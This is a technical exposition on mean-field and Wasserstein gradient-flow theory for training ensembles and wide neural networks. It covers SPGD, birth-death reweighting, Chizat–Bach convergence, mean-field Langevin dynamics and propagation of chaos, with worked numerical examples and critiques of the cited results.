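As a numerical check, suppose h_θ(x) = tanh(θx), with one training example, x = 1, labelled +1, and half the mass at θ = 0 and half at θ = 1. The ensemble outputs 0.38, so the exponential loss is 0.683. The model at θ = 0 moves up with velocity 0.683, while the model at θ = 1 moves up with velocity 0.287 because tanh is flatter there. The mean squared velocity is 0.275, so a step of η = 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.0275. The actual drop is 0.0268.

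Both velocities contain the factor l′(−yh_μ(x)), which depends on the output of the whole ensemble, so the models are trained jointly even though they share no parameters. With the exponential or logistic loss, this factor shrinks as the ensemble's margin on an example grows, so each model responds less to that example.

The same velocity comes from penalising distance directly. At each step, we can choose the measure that minimises

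L(μ) + W₂(μ, μₖ)²/(2τ),

where τ is the step size. This is the JKO scheme, named after Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto. For small τ, Peyré shows by a formal expansion that each θ should minimise ∇V(θ)·ξ + ‖ξ‖²/(2τ), whose solution is ξ = −τ∇V(θ). This is why the continuous movement is called the Wasserstein gradient flow of the loss.

Models can move without changing their measure, as when mass spread evenly around a circle rotates. Acciaio, Heiss and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Large Neural Networks via Mean-Field Formulation*, exclude this motion in the standard way, by choosing the velocity field with the smallest mean square. A sufficiently regular path of measures has exactly one such field, and its root mean square equals the path's speed in W₂. The field −∇V_μ already has this property, so the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of that speed. They note that,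 without further assumptions, more than one path following −∇V_μ can start from the same measure.

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the training of wide networks in the same terms. They treat the neurons' parameters as interacting particles and show that the particles' distribution follows 2-Wasserstein gradient descent on a convex landscape, although the loss isn't convex in the parameters.

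But the flow does not move along mixtures, the paths on which this landscape is convex. In the earlier tanh(abx) example, mixing the two equally good settings left the loss unchanged, but moving a point mass straight from one to the other would take it through the higher loss at (0, 0). The flow can therefore get stuck even though the loss is convex in the measure.

### SPGD's ideal algorithm and its guarantee

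Computing the velocity exactly takes a pass through the whole training set. SPGD uses one random example at a time, as stochastic gradient descent does for a single network, and takes steps of finite size. Starting from a measure μ₀, each step of the ideal algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a training example (x′, y′) at random.
2. Compute the current ensemble's output h_μ(x′).
3. Move every θ to θ + η l′(−y′h_μ(x′)) y′ ∇_θh_θ(x′), where η is the learning rate.

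The displacement in the third step is −ηs_μ(θ, x′, y′), which on average equals ηv_μ(θ). The algorithm is idealised because the second step requires an exact average over a possibly infinite set of models. A practical version estimates this average from a finite sample.

A single step can raise the loss, since an example may pull the models in a direction that hurts on the others. Nitanda and Suzuki's descent lemma bounds the expected result. For a small enough η, the measure μ⁺ after one step satisfies

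E[L(μ⁺)] ≤ L(μ) − ηE_μ‖v_μ(θ)‖² + η²G,

where G is a constant that depends on the smoothness and size of l and h. The middle term is the decrease the flow predicts, and the last covers the errors from taking a finite step along one example's gradient. With a small η, the decrease outweighs the error unless the velocity is already close to zero.

The full lemma also allows a matrix A_μ(θ) to rescale the step, which gives counterparts of natural-gradient and quasi-Newton methods. The printed lemma has a sign error, because it defines ζ = −A⁻¹s and then moves the models by −ηζ, which would push them uphill. The appendix proof moves them by +ηζ, and the algorithm also has the right sign, so the error doesn't affect the result.

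The convergence theorem follows by adding up the descent lemma over t steps. The total decrease cannot exceed L(μ₀) − inf L, the gap between the initial loss and the lowest achievable one. The expected squared velocity, averaged over the steps, is therefore at most

(L(μ₀) − inf L)/(ηt) + ηG.

To bring this below a small target ε, set η = ε/(2G), which makes the second term ε/2. The first term is also at most ε/2 after

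t = 4G(L(μ₀) − inf L)/ε²

steps. With a step size of order ε, then, about 1/ε² steps are enough. For illustration, take the exponential loss, start from an ensemble that outputs 0 everywhere, and put G = 1. The gap is then at most 0.63, so ε = 0.01 takes about 25,000 steps and ε = 0.001 about 2.5 million. Since ε bounds the squared velocity, ε = 0.01 corresponds to a typical velocity of 0.1. The bound is on an average over steps, so it guarantees that some measure along the way meets the target in expectation, though not necessarily the last one.

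This matches the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex function of finitely many variables, and the guarantee is equally limited. A small average velocity means the measure is nearly stationary, but its loss can still be high. Suppose all the mass is at θ = −10 in the tanh(θx) example. The ensemble outputs almost exactly −1 when the label is +1, and its exponential loss is 2.72, the worst possible. Yet tanh is so flat there that the squared velocity is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below any practical target. A stationary measure is guaranteed to be optimal only under further conditions, including conditions on how widely the mass is spread.

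### Gradient descent on the transport map

Each SPGD step moves the models by a map, so SPGD can also be described as learning a single map from parameter vectors to parameter vectors, the composition of these steps. For a fixed initial measure μ₀, let φₖ(θ) be the position after k steps of the model that started at θ. The current measure is then φₖ♯μ₀, and the loss becomes a function of φₖ.

Nitanda and Suzuki repeat their expansion for this function. If φ changes to φ + τ, where τ is a small function, the loss changes by about

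E_μ₀[E_S[s_μ(φ(θ), x, y)]·τ(θ)], with μ = φ♯μ₀.

This has the form of a gradient multiplied by a displacement, except that the "vectors" are functions of θ and the inner product is an average under μ₀. Replacing the average over the training set by a single random example gives the update

φₖ₊₁(θ) = φₖ(θ) − ηs_μ(φₖ(θ), x′, y′),

which is exactly the SPGD step. For a fixed μ₀, SPGD is thus stochastic functional gradient descent on the transport map. Boosting has a functional-gradient interpretation too, but there the function takes an input x and returns a vote, and each step adds a base model to it.

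When described in terms of the map φ, SPGD resembles ordinary stochastic gradient descent, so similar convergence arguments apply. However, the loss is generally not convex in φ, and many maps can describe the same ensemble. For example, if μ₀ is symmetric about zero, the identity map and the map that sends every θ to −θ produce the same measure. Nitanda and Suzuki consider the description in terms of the measure better for understanding the problem, because it makes convexity and the optimality conditions visible.

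After T steps, the map is a composition of T small moves, each of which adds a correction to its input. The layers of a residual network, a common design for deep neural networks, have the same form, so running SPGD builds a kind of residual network, one layer per step. This network takes a parameter vector drawn from μ₀ and outputs the parameter vector of a trained base model. The training data never pass through its layers as inputs. Each layer stays fixed once the algorithm has added it, whereas training an ordinary residual network adjusts all the layers together.

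Each layer sends θ to θ + c∇_θh_θ(x′), where c = ηl′(−y′h_μ(x′))y′ is a single number, so storing the layer only takes the example x′ and the value of c. A user can get another member of the ensemble by drawing a fresh θ from μ₀ and passing it through all T layers, without retraining.

If the steps are small enough, they never merge two different models. Let Λ bound how fast the displacement ξ changes with θ, so that ‖ξ(θ) − ξ(θ′)‖ ≤ Λ‖θ − θ′‖. If a step of size η < 1/Λ sent θ and θ′ to the same place, then ‖θ − θ′‖ = η‖ξ(θ) − ξ(θ′)‖ ≤ ηΛ‖θ − θ′‖. Since ηΛ < 1, this is possible only if θ = θ′. Under Nitanda and Suzuki's smoothness conditions, the inverse of the step is also smooth, so a measure that starts with a continuous density keeps one after any finite number of steps.

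Transport is limited because it can't change the number of models or their weights. If a poor model is at a point where the gradient is zero, it stays there and keeps its original weight in the ensemble.

### Flows that change the weights

A gradient flow depends on the distance as well as on the loss. In the small-step problem, we can replace W₂ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the weights that two measures give to each location and ignores how far apart the locations are. Rotskoff, Jelassi and colleagues (2019), in *Global convergence of neuron birth-death dynamics*, show that each step then minimises

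L(μ) + KL(μ ‖ μₖ)/(ατ),

where α sets the speed of reweighting. For small τ, the solution multiplies the mass at each θ by approximately exp(−ατV_μ(θ)) and rescales the total to one. In continuous time, mass grows where V is below its current average V̄ = E_μ[V_μ] and shrinks where V is above it. This is usually called the Fisher–Rao gradient flow. Rotskoff and colleagues add it to the transport flow. They work with the squared error, but the chain rule gives the same formulas for other smooth losses.

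| Flow | Change in the measure, ∂ₜμ | Rate at which the loss falls | Stationary when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | ∇·(μ∇V) | E_μ‖∇V‖² | V is flat at every location with mass |
| Reweighting | −α(V − V̄)μ | α × the variance of V under μ | V is equal at all locations with mass |
| Both | the sum of the two | the sum of the two | both conditions hold |

The network tanh(abx) again shows the difference between transport and reweighting. Initially, 99% of the mass is at (0, 0) and 1% is at (1, 1), and the single example is x = 1, labelled +1. Under transport alone, the models at (0, 0) never move, because their gradient is exactly zero. The other 1% can improve, but it can add at most 0.01 to the output, so the loss stays above 0.99. Under reweighting alone with α = 1, the share at (1, 1) reaches one half at about time 6.8 and then approaches one, and the loss falls towards 0.47, the lowest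 these two models allow. Under both flows together, mass transfers to the better model while that model's parameters keep improving, and the loss approaches its lower limit of 0.37.

Reweighting can thus transfer mass between distant models without passing through the poor ones in between. But it only multiplies existing mass, so it cannot put mass where there is none. If all the mass starts at (0, 0), neither flow changes anything. Rotskoff and colleagues write in their introduction that the global minimum is the only fixed point of the combined flow, but this example contradicts the claim if it covers all initial measures. They prove a narrower result, that if the flow starts with mass everywhere in the parameter space and converges, the limit is a global minimiser.

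The two flows also differ in how fast they approach a minimum. Rotskoff and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which V does not depend on μ and has a single lowest point. Reweighting quickly gathers mass near that point, and transport then shrinks the remaining gap exponentially. Without transport, the gap shrinks only like 1/t, because reweighting can only shift mass to models that started ever closer to the minimum.

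With a finite number of equally weighted neurons, Rotskoff and colleagues carry out the reweighting by births and deaths. After each gradient step of length Δt, their algorithm deletes a neuron whose V is above average with probability

1 − exp(−α(V − V̄)Δt),

and duplicates a neuron whose V is below average with the corresponding probability for |V − V̄|. It then deletes or duplicates neurons at random to restore the original number. With α = 1 and Δt = 0.1, a neuron whose V is 0.5 above the average has a 4.9% chance of deletion at each step. The extra computation is small, because the gradient for a neuron's output weight already supplies most of what is needed to calculate V.

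The births and deaths also add noise. For n neurons, the random fluctuations around the infinite-neuron flow are of order √(α/n). A very large α therefore makes a finite network erratic, even though it speeds up the infinite-neuron flow. The noise fades as the flow approaches a minimiser, because V becomes equal across the surviving neurons and few births or deaths occur.

A duplicate starts in the same place as the original and receives the same gradient, so at first it only adds weight there. Rotskoff and colleagues advise against using births and deaths without gradient descent, since they can only reweight existing neurons. They also describe a variant that replaces some of the deleted neurons with new ones, drawn from a fixed distribution over the parameter space. Each new neuron has an output weight of zero, so it doesn't change the network's output at first, but gradient descent can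 then train it from a location that no existing neuron occupied.

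## When the flow reaches the best measure

The loss L(μ) is convex, so a measure that no mixture can improve is a global minimum. Gradient flow can stop at a worse measure, because it stops under a weaker condition. Every model moves with velocity −∇V_μ(θ), so the flow is at rest once V_μ is flat wherever μ has mass. Global optimality also depends on the height of V_μ:

- stationary: ∇V_μ(θ) = 0 wherever μ has mass
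- globally optimal: V_μ(θ) ≥ E_μ[V_μ] for every θ in the parameter space

V_μ is the score with its sign reversed, so the condition on height is the same as the earlier test that no model scores above the ensemble's average. A stationary measure can fail this test if it has mass in two places where V_μ is flat but takes different values, or if it has no mass in a region where V_μ is lower than it is where the mass sits.

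### A single point stays a single point

Suppose the base model is h_θ(x) = sin(θx), the training inputs are x = 1 and x = 2, both labelled +1, and the loss is exponential. Values of θ between −π and π cover every pair of outputs the base model can produce on these inputs. The best measure puts all its mass near θ = 0.96 and has a loss of 0.42.

If all the mass is at θ = −2.93 instead, the outputs are −0.21 and 0.41, and the loss is 0.95. V_μ has a local minimum there, with a value of −0.01, so the flow doesn't move. But V_μ is −0.82 at θ = 1.03. Shifting 1% of the mass to that point would lower the loss by 0.008, but the flow can't make that shift. Nitanda and Suzuki point out that a point mass remains a point mass, so its position follows ordinary gradient descent on a single model and can end at a local minimum.

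The stuck measure is a local minimum only among displacements that move every model by a small amount, which are the only ones the flow uses. It is not a local minimum in the Wasserstein distance W₂, because moving 0.01% of the mass from −2.93 to 1.03 lowers the loss and changes the measure by only 0.04.

Spreading the mass out a little doesn't help. If it starts evenly spread between −2.98 and −2.88, V_μ curves upwards across the whole interval, so the models move towards one another and the loss again approaches 0.95.

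Starting with some mass everywhere can also fail. Suppose 90% of the mass starts in that narrow interval and the other 10% is spread evenly from −π to π. The 10% can move to better parameters, but the 90% never leaves its valley, where sin θ is negative, because this loss gives it no downhill path out. Transport also can't take weight away from these poor models. The ensemble's output at x = 1 therefore never exceeds 0.1, and the loss stays above 0.63.

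### The interior optimality theorem

Nitanda and Suzuki's strongest optimality result is about measures that are already spread out. Call the smallest closed set that contains all of a measure's mass its support. Suppose that l is convex, that l and h_θ are continuously differentiable, and that a measure μ* has three properties:

- it has a continuous density
- its support is compact and has a smooth boundary
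- the velocity is zero wherever it has mass

According to their Theorem 6, if μ* is stationary, no measure with a continuous density and a support inside that of μ* has a lower loss. This also holds for measures without a continuous density, such as a collection of point masses, if their support lies in the interior of the support of μ*.

The proof is by contradiction. Let q* be the density of μ*, and suppose that a better measure μ′ has density q′ on the same support Ω. By convexity, the average of V_μ* under μ′ must be lower than under μ*. Nitanda and Suzuki then write the difference between the two densities as a rearrangement of mass inside Ω, by solving

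Δψ = q′ − q* inside Ω, with ∂ψ/∂n = 0 on the boundary.

This is a Neumann problem, an equation that fixes the flow across the boundary. The flux −∇ψ turns q* into q′, and the boundary condition keeps any mass from leaving Ω. Integrating by parts gives

∫ V_μ* (q′ − q*) dθ = −∫ ∇V_μ* · ∇ψ dθ = 0,

because ∇V_μ* is zero throughout Ω. The two averages are therefore equal, which contradicts the assumption that μ′ is better. The full proof first smooths both densities, so that the equation has a smooth solution, and then bounds ψ as the smoothing vanishes.

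The theorem also requires the support to be connected, which its statement omits. If the support has two separate pieces, no flux inside it can carry mass from one to the other. Suppose there is one training example, labelled +1, and a smooth base model outputs 0 for θ between 0 and 1 and 0.5 for θ between 2 and 3. A measure with half its mass on each interval is stationary, because the output is constant on each. Its exponential loss is 0.78, but moving all the mass to the second interval would lower it to 0.61. With a connected support, the theorem holds and has a shorter proof. A function whose gradient is zero throughout a connected region is constant there, so V_μ* has the same average under every measure on that region.

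The theorem gives no information about models outside the support, where V_μ* may be much lower. Nitanda and Suzuki interpret it as showing that optimisation continues as long as the current support contains a better measure. That is true at any finite time, since small steps preserve a continuous density. But progress can become arbitrarily slow, and the limit need not have a density. For example, the shrinking cloud of sine models has a density at every finite time and is never stationary, yet its loss approaches 0.95.

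For some standard base models, the theorem's conditions are almost never satisfied. With h_θ(x) = tanh(θ·x) and the exponential or logistic loss, V_μ is a weighted sum of the functions tanh(θ·xⱼ), with nonzero weights. If the training inputs are all nonzero and no two are equal or opposite, this sum cannot be constant on any open region, because tanh curves of different steepness don't cancel. Then no measure with a continuous density is stationary. The flow must either approach a measure without a continuous density or send some of its mass towards infinity, and the theorem covers neither case.

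Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, describe the 2017 result as proving optimality, in some cases, over measures with smaller support. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, instead list the 2017 paper among those that proved global convergence under appropriate conditions. Theorem 6 supports only Chizat and Bach's narrower description.

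### Global convergence when models can grow

Chizat and Bach proved that the flow can escape such traps if gradient descent can also make each model's contribution larger or smaller. Their theorem relies on homogeneity, meaning that scaling some of a model's parameters scales its output by a fixed power. For example, a neuron a·max(0, b·x) is 2-homogeneous, because doubling both a and b quadruples its output. A model wφ_θ(x) with a bounded φ is 1-homogeneous in its output weight w. The main conditions are:

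- the loss is smooth and convex in the ensemble's output
- the models, and any penalty on them, are homogeneous in one of these two ways
- the initial measure is spread widely enough, which for 2-homogeneous models can mean mass in every direction, and for the others mass at w = 0 for every θ
- the flow converges to some limit in W₂

A technical regularity condition also applies, and it mainly excludes artificial functions. Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimum over all non-negative measures, whatever their total mass.

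Bach and Chizat give a short proof for smooth 2-homogeneous models. Write a model's parameters as a length r and a direction η, so that its contribution to the output is proportional to r². The flow changes the length at the rate

dr/dt = −2rV(η),

where V(η) is the first variation at length one. Models grow in directions where V is negative and shrink where it is positive, so ordinary gradient descent produces the kind of reweighting that Rotskoff and colleagues added as a separate flow. The proof has three steps:

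1. The flow moves directions around the sphere smoothly and never merges them. If the initial measure covers every direction, it still does at every later time.
2. Suppose the flow converges to a limit that is not a global minimum. V must then be negative in some directions. Choose a level v < 0 above the minimum of V at which the gradient of V is not zero, and let K be the set of directions where V is at most v.
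3. Near the limit, directions can enter K but not leave it. The weight in K is positive, by the first step, and grows at least as fast as exp(2|v|t). It would become infinite, which contradicts convergence.

Without homogeneity, the third step fails. The 90/10 sine ensemble has mass at every θ, but its good models can never have more than a 10% share of the prediction. If each model had a free output weight, the good models' outputs could grow until they outweighed the rest.

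A finite number of neurons can't exactly meet the requirement on the initial spread, and small networks can fail to reach the global minimum. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks on data from a four-neuron network. Training found the global minimum with 10 and 100 neurons but not with 5. In a signal-recovery problem with five spikes, it succeeded with 10 particles but not with 6. Bach and Chizat later ran 30 repetitions with 100-dimensional inputs and a 10-neuron target. Small networks still got stuck in local minima, but the success rate rose quickly towards one as the width increased beyond 10. These are synthetic problems with a known small solution, so they don't show how many neurons are needed for real data.

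The theorem assumes that the flow converges, which can fail. With the logistic loss, no penalty and separable data, the output weights grow forever, as they do in boosting. Even when the flow stays bounded, Chizat and Bach could not rule out that it never settles, though they consider this unlikely. The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Bach and Chizat write that they cannot bound the running time, and that their estimates of the number of neurons needed grow exponentially with time. The result applies to networks with one hidden layer. It excludes ReLU neurons in their usual form, which are not differentiable everywhere, although Chizat and Bach prove a version for a different parameterisation of the same functions.

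The theorem doesn't cover SPGD's binary base models, because they end in a tanh and have no free output weight. Adding an output weight would provide the homogeneity it requires, but would also remove the limit on the L1 norm. Chizat and Bach allow a penalty on |w| instead of that limit, but then someone has to choose the penalty's strength.

### Adding noise

Another way out of a valley is to shake the models. Mean-field Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step and a weight-decay penalty λ′‖θ‖² that pulls the models towards zero. With U_μ(θ) = V_μ(θ) + λ′‖θ‖², each model moves by

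θ ← θ − η∇U_μ(θ) + √(2λη) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian vector and λ sets the noise level. In the limit of small steps and infinitely many models, the density q of the measure follows

∂ₜq = ∇·(q∇U_μ) + λΔq.

The last term describes diffusion. It puts some mass everywhere at once, so no region stays empty, and it lets models climb out of valleys. It also changes the objective. The dynamics is the Wasserstein gradient flow of

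L(μ) + λ′E_μ‖θ‖² + λE_μ[log q(θ)].

The final term is λ times the negative entropy, which is low for spread-out measures and infinite for a point mass. Without weight decay, the problem would have no solution when the base models are bounded, because spreading the mass further out would reduce the entropy term without limit.

The penalised objective has exactly one minimiser, and its density has the Gibbs form

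q*(θ) ∝ exp(−U_μ*(θ)/λ).

This equation has to be solved for the minimiser μ*, because U_μ* itself depends on μ*. If λ = 0.1 and U_μ* is 0.5 lower at one parameter than at another, the density at the first is e⁵ (about 148) times as high. Some of the mass remains on poor models, but the amount depends on how poor they are, not on where the flow started.

Chen, Ren and Wang (2023), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, recount that convergence to this minimiser was first proved without a rate. Two independent papers then showed that it is exponentially fast. One was by Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, and the other was by Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*. Both compare the current density q with the Gibbs density p ∝ exp(−U_μ/λ) that the current U_μ would produce if it stayed fixed:

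1. The objective falls at the rate λ²I, where I = E_μ‖∇log(q/p)‖² measures how much the slopes of the two log-densities differ.
2. A log-Sobolev inequality with constant α means that KL(q ‖ p) ≤ I/(2α), so the rate can be small only if q is close to p.
3. Because the loss is convex, the gap between the current objective and its minimum is at most λKL(q ‖ p).

Together, these make the gap shrink at least as fast as exp(−2αλt). The third step rules out a failure of the noiseless flow, which can stop at a measure that isn't optimal. With noise, the flow stops only if q = p, and convexity then guarantees that q is optimal.

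For training-set losses, Nitanda and colleagues also prove that λKL(q ‖ p) equals a duality gap, the difference between the current objective and a computable lower bound on the minimum. A user can therefore estimate how far the objective is above its minimum without knowing the minimum. In their test with 1,000 tanh neurons and 1,000 training examples, the objective and the lower bound came close together towards the end of training.

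### The log-Sobolev constant

The constant α depends on the shape of the Gibbs densities. It is large for a density with a single peak and tiny for one whose peaks are far apart with almost no mass between them, because noise takes a long time to move models from one peak to another. Weight decay alone gives a Gaussian with α = 2λ′/λ. For the logistic loss and base models with outputs between −K and K, Chizat shows that the data can reduce this value by at most a factor of exp(2K/λ).

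A later estimate uses slopes instead of outputs. Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, give

α = (2λ′/λ) exp(−R′²/(2λλ′) − 4R′/√(2λλ′)),

where R′ bounds the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to a model's parameters. Both estimates apply to the logistic loss with tanh(θ·x) models and inputs of length at most one, where K = R′ = 1. The times in the table are for the gap to shrink to a tenth, and a step of size η covers η units of time.

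| λ = λ′ | α from Chizat's bound | Time | α from the 2025 formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.072 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.037 | 63 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,400 |
| 0.2 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 63,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 10¹² |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 6 × 10³⁴ |

These α values are worst-case lower bounds, so the times are upper limits, not predictions. The large difference between two valid bounds for the same problem shows how loose they can be. Still, at λ = 0.1 even the better bound gives no useful guarantee. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki's bound for finite steps is worse. The number of steps it requires to come within ε of the minimum grows like 1/(εα²λ²), up to a logarithm. With α = 4 × 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01, that is about 10²¹ steps, ignoring constants.

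More noise (larger λ) makes the guarantee useful but limits what the ensemble can learn. At λ = 1, the data can make one model at most e², or 7.4, times as likely as another, relative to the bell curve that weight decay alone would produce. At λ = 0.1, the limit is e²⁰, or about 500 million. The same factor slows convergence in Chizat's bound.

The 2025 paper did remove the exponential dependence on 1/λ from the error due to using finitely many particles. A 2024 approach had also achieved this, but with a worse time rate. The exponent in the 2024 rate contains a term of order 1/(λ²λ′³), which is 100,000 at λ = λ′ = 0.1 before constants, compared with 78 in the 2025 formula. But the time needed still grows exponentially as the noise and weight decay get weaker.

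One can also reduce the noise during training, so that the entropy penalty gradually disappears. Chizat proved that the objective without the entropy term then converges to its minimum, provided that λ decreases no faster than C / log t for a sufficiently large constant C. The remaining gap is at most proportional to log log t / log t, a ratio that falls to 0.1 only at about t = 3 × 10¹⁵. In the worst case, a faster schedule can prevent convergence.

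Chizat's experiment used a much faster schedule, with noise proportional to 1/t. The task was to use 50 particles to match a distribution of ten points on a two-dimensional torus. Chizat switched the noise off after 800 iterations. The runs with decreasing noise consistently ended with a lower loss than noiseless gradient descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima. So noise can help long before the theory guarantees it, at least on a small problem. Chizat also notes that the proof depends entirely on noise, and so cannot explain why noiseless training often succeeds.

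## From a measure to finitely many particles

The flows in the last two sections move a measure, but a computer can store only a finite list of parameter vectors, called particles. SPGD's ideal algorithm uses the ensemble's exact output h_μ(x′), which Nitanda and Suzuki estimate by averaging the outputs of M particles. They give two versions of the algorithm, which differ in where the particles come from.

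### Two practical versions of SPGD

The first version builds the residual network described earlier, one stored map per step. After k steps, the next step works as follows:

1. Draw M fresh parameter vectors from the initial measure μ₀.
2. Push each of them through all k stored maps.
3. Draw a training example (x′, y′) and average the M outputs at x′ to get an estimate ĥ.
4. Store a new map, which sends θ to θ + ηl′(−y′ĥ)y′∇_θh_θ(x′).

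Given the stored maps, the fresh particles are independent draws from the current measure, so their average output is an unbiased estimate of the ensemble's. But each step has to repeat all the earlier moves for its M fresh particles, so T steps take about MT²/2 gradient evaluations, or five billion for M = 100 and T = 10,000.

The second version draws M particles once and keeps them. Each iteration moves all the particles by the rule in step 4, with ĥ equal to their average output. The same run now takes only a million gradient evaluations. Nitanda and Suzuki used this version in their experiments. In a toy test, 20 particles, each the tanh of a linear function, learned to separate points on two concentric circles, which no single particle can do. On real datasets they used 10 or 30 particles and added momentum.

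### The second version is SGD on an equal vote

Suppose we had never heard of infinite ensembles and simply wanted to train M models with equal votes. On one example, the loss is l(−y′ĥ), where ĥ = (1/M) Σᵢ h_θᵢ(x′). Its gradient with respect to the parameters of model i is

−(1/M) l′(−y′ĥ) y′ ∇_θh_θᵢ(x′).

Stochastic gradient descent with learning rate r therefore moves θᵢ by (r/M) l′(−y′ĥ) y′ ∇_θh_θᵢ(x′), which is the SPGD step with r = Mη. Nitanda and Suzuki state the equivalence without mentioning the factor M, which matters when comparing ensembles of different sizes. If r is fixed, each model in an ensemble of 1,000 moves a tenth as far per step as it would in an ensemble of 100. Fixing η instead makes the speed independent of M, so the particles can approach a common limit as M grows.

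For a worked step, let h_θ(x) = tanh(θx) and η = 0.5, with the exponential loss. There is one training example, x = 1 with label +1, and there are two particles, at 0.5 and −0.2. Their outputs are 0.462 and −0.197, which average 0.132, so the loss is exp(−0.132) = 0.876. For this loss, l′ has the same value.

| Particle | Output | Slope of tanh | Move: 0.5 × 0.876 × slope | New position | New output |
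|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.786 | 0.344 | 0.844 | 0.688 |
| −0.2 | −0.197 | 0.961 | 0.421 | 0.221 | 0.217 |

The new average output is 0.453, and the loss falls to 0.636. Ordinary SGD with a learning rate of 1 would take the same step on this two-member ensemble.

The particles interact only through the shared factor l′ = 0.876. If the second particle had started at 2 instead of −0.2, the average output would have been 0.713 and the factor 0.490. The first particle would then have moved by 0.193 instead of 0.344, although its own position and output would have been the same.

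The second version trains a finite ensemble by ordinary SGD. The measure still motivates drawing the initial particles independently from a spread-out μ₀ and scaling the learning rate with M. If we store the move made at each step, we can also add new members after training, as in the first version, though the original M particles will have determined all of those moves.

SPGD's convergence theorem allows any initial measure with a finite second moment, including one made of M point masses. From that start, the ideal algorithm and the second version are identical, so there is no approximation error, and about 1/ε² steps bring even an ensemble of two models close to a stationary point. The global optimality results assume spread-out mass, so they are relevant to M particles only if the particles stay close to the measure they represent.

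### Where the approximation error comes from

The particles start as M independent draws from μ₀, so their average output has a mean squared Monte Carlo error of v/M, where v is the variance of a single model's output. If θ is a standard Gaussian and the output is tanh(θ), v is about 0.39, so the typical error is 0.06 with 100 particles and 0.006 with 10,000.

Training then makes the particles dependent, because each one's move depends on the positions of all the others. If every pair of outputs has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

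v(1/M + (1 − 1/M)ρ).

With M = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, this variance is eleven times its value for independent particles, and more particles would hardly reduce it unless ρ also fell. A negative correlation would bring the variance below the independent value, and to zero at ρ = −1/999.

Propagation of chaos is the result that this dependence fades as M grows. "Chaos" means independence, and "propagation" means that particles drawn independently at the start stay approximately independent as they evolve. Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Sharp Propagation of Chaos for Mean Field Langevin Dynamics, Control, and Games*, define it to mean that, for any fixed k, the joint distribution of k particles approaches that of k independent draws from the mean-field measure. Equivalently, the empirical distribution of all the particles approaches that measure, but a rate for one statement doesn't easily give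 a sharp rate for the other.

A common proof pairs each particle with an imaginary twin that starts in the same place but moves with the velocity the infinite ensemble would give it. The twins do not interact, so they stay independent, and their average output has only Monte Carlo error. The proof then bounds the gap between each particle and its twin. Random velocity errors of order 1/√M open the gap, which can then widen even without further errors because the velocity varies with position. Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast a quantity can grow when its growth rate is proportional to its size, bounds the squared output error by a term of order exp(Λt)/M, where Λ depends on how sharply the velocity varies.

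That bound is useful only for short training runs. With Λ = 1 and constants ignored, guaranteeing a squared error of 0.01 takes 2.2 million particles at t = 10 and 49 billion at t = 20.

The exponential comes from assuming that gaps always widen at the worst possible rate. In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) follow the actual rate instead. They study problems in which a few "teacher" neurons generate the labels. The number of neurons needed grows only polynomially with the input dimension and the training time if the landscape is strongly convex near each teacher and a small displacement of any one neuron has little average effect on the neurons. They check these conditions for a class of targets that depend on a single direction in the d-dimensional input space, where training takes at least on the order of d²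 units of time.

### Long training without noise

The dependence that training creates between neurons can reduce the error. In *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) studied the difference between a network of M neurons and its infinite limit, multiplied by √M so that it doesn't vanish as M grows. They found that this difference has two parts, the error that fresh sampling from the current measure would give and the effect of the initial sampling error on the neurons' later paths.

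In the long run, the second contribution tends to offset the first. Under several sets of conditions, the mean squared difference, averaged over time, ends no higher than the error from drawing M new neurons from the final measure. The scaled difference vanishes if the infinite network comes to fit the training data exactly, its squared-error loss falls faster than 1/t², and the output weights are trainable. The gradients for all the neurons depend on the same remaining errors, so when a random draw makes the output too high on some training example, every neuron receives a gradient that lowers it.

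The error here is measured on the training inputs, so for a finite dataset the result doesn't show that two networks agree on other inputs. Chen and colleagues also let the width go to infinity before the time does, which gives no bound for a particular M. In their experiments, they trained networks of several widths to match a teacher network with two neurons, using 20 random starts per width. The squared fluctuations stayed proportional to 1/M and mostly decayed during training, though they rose in the first few epochs (passes through the data) when the output weights started at zero.

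*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a bound for finite widths that holds at all times. The bound also assumes squared error without noise, and requires the infinite network's excess loss to fall faster than 1/t². If the loss falls like t⁻ᶜ with c > 2, the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks' outputs is of order M^(−c/6) or 1/M, whichever is larger, up to logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension and the smoothness of the problem.

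The proof tracks the gaps between the neurons and their twins. Non-convex parts of the landscape widen these gaps, but only at a rate proportional to the square root of the loss, so the effect fades as the loss falls. Interaction between the neurons narrows the gaps. Up to a time of order M^(1/6), the gaps stay small enough to keep the two networks' outputs close. After that, both losses are already small and gradient flow can't raise them, so both outputs stay near the target and therefore near each other. With a million neurons and constants ignored, M^(1/6) is 10, and the loss at t = 10 is 0.001 for c = 3 and 0.000001 for c = 6.

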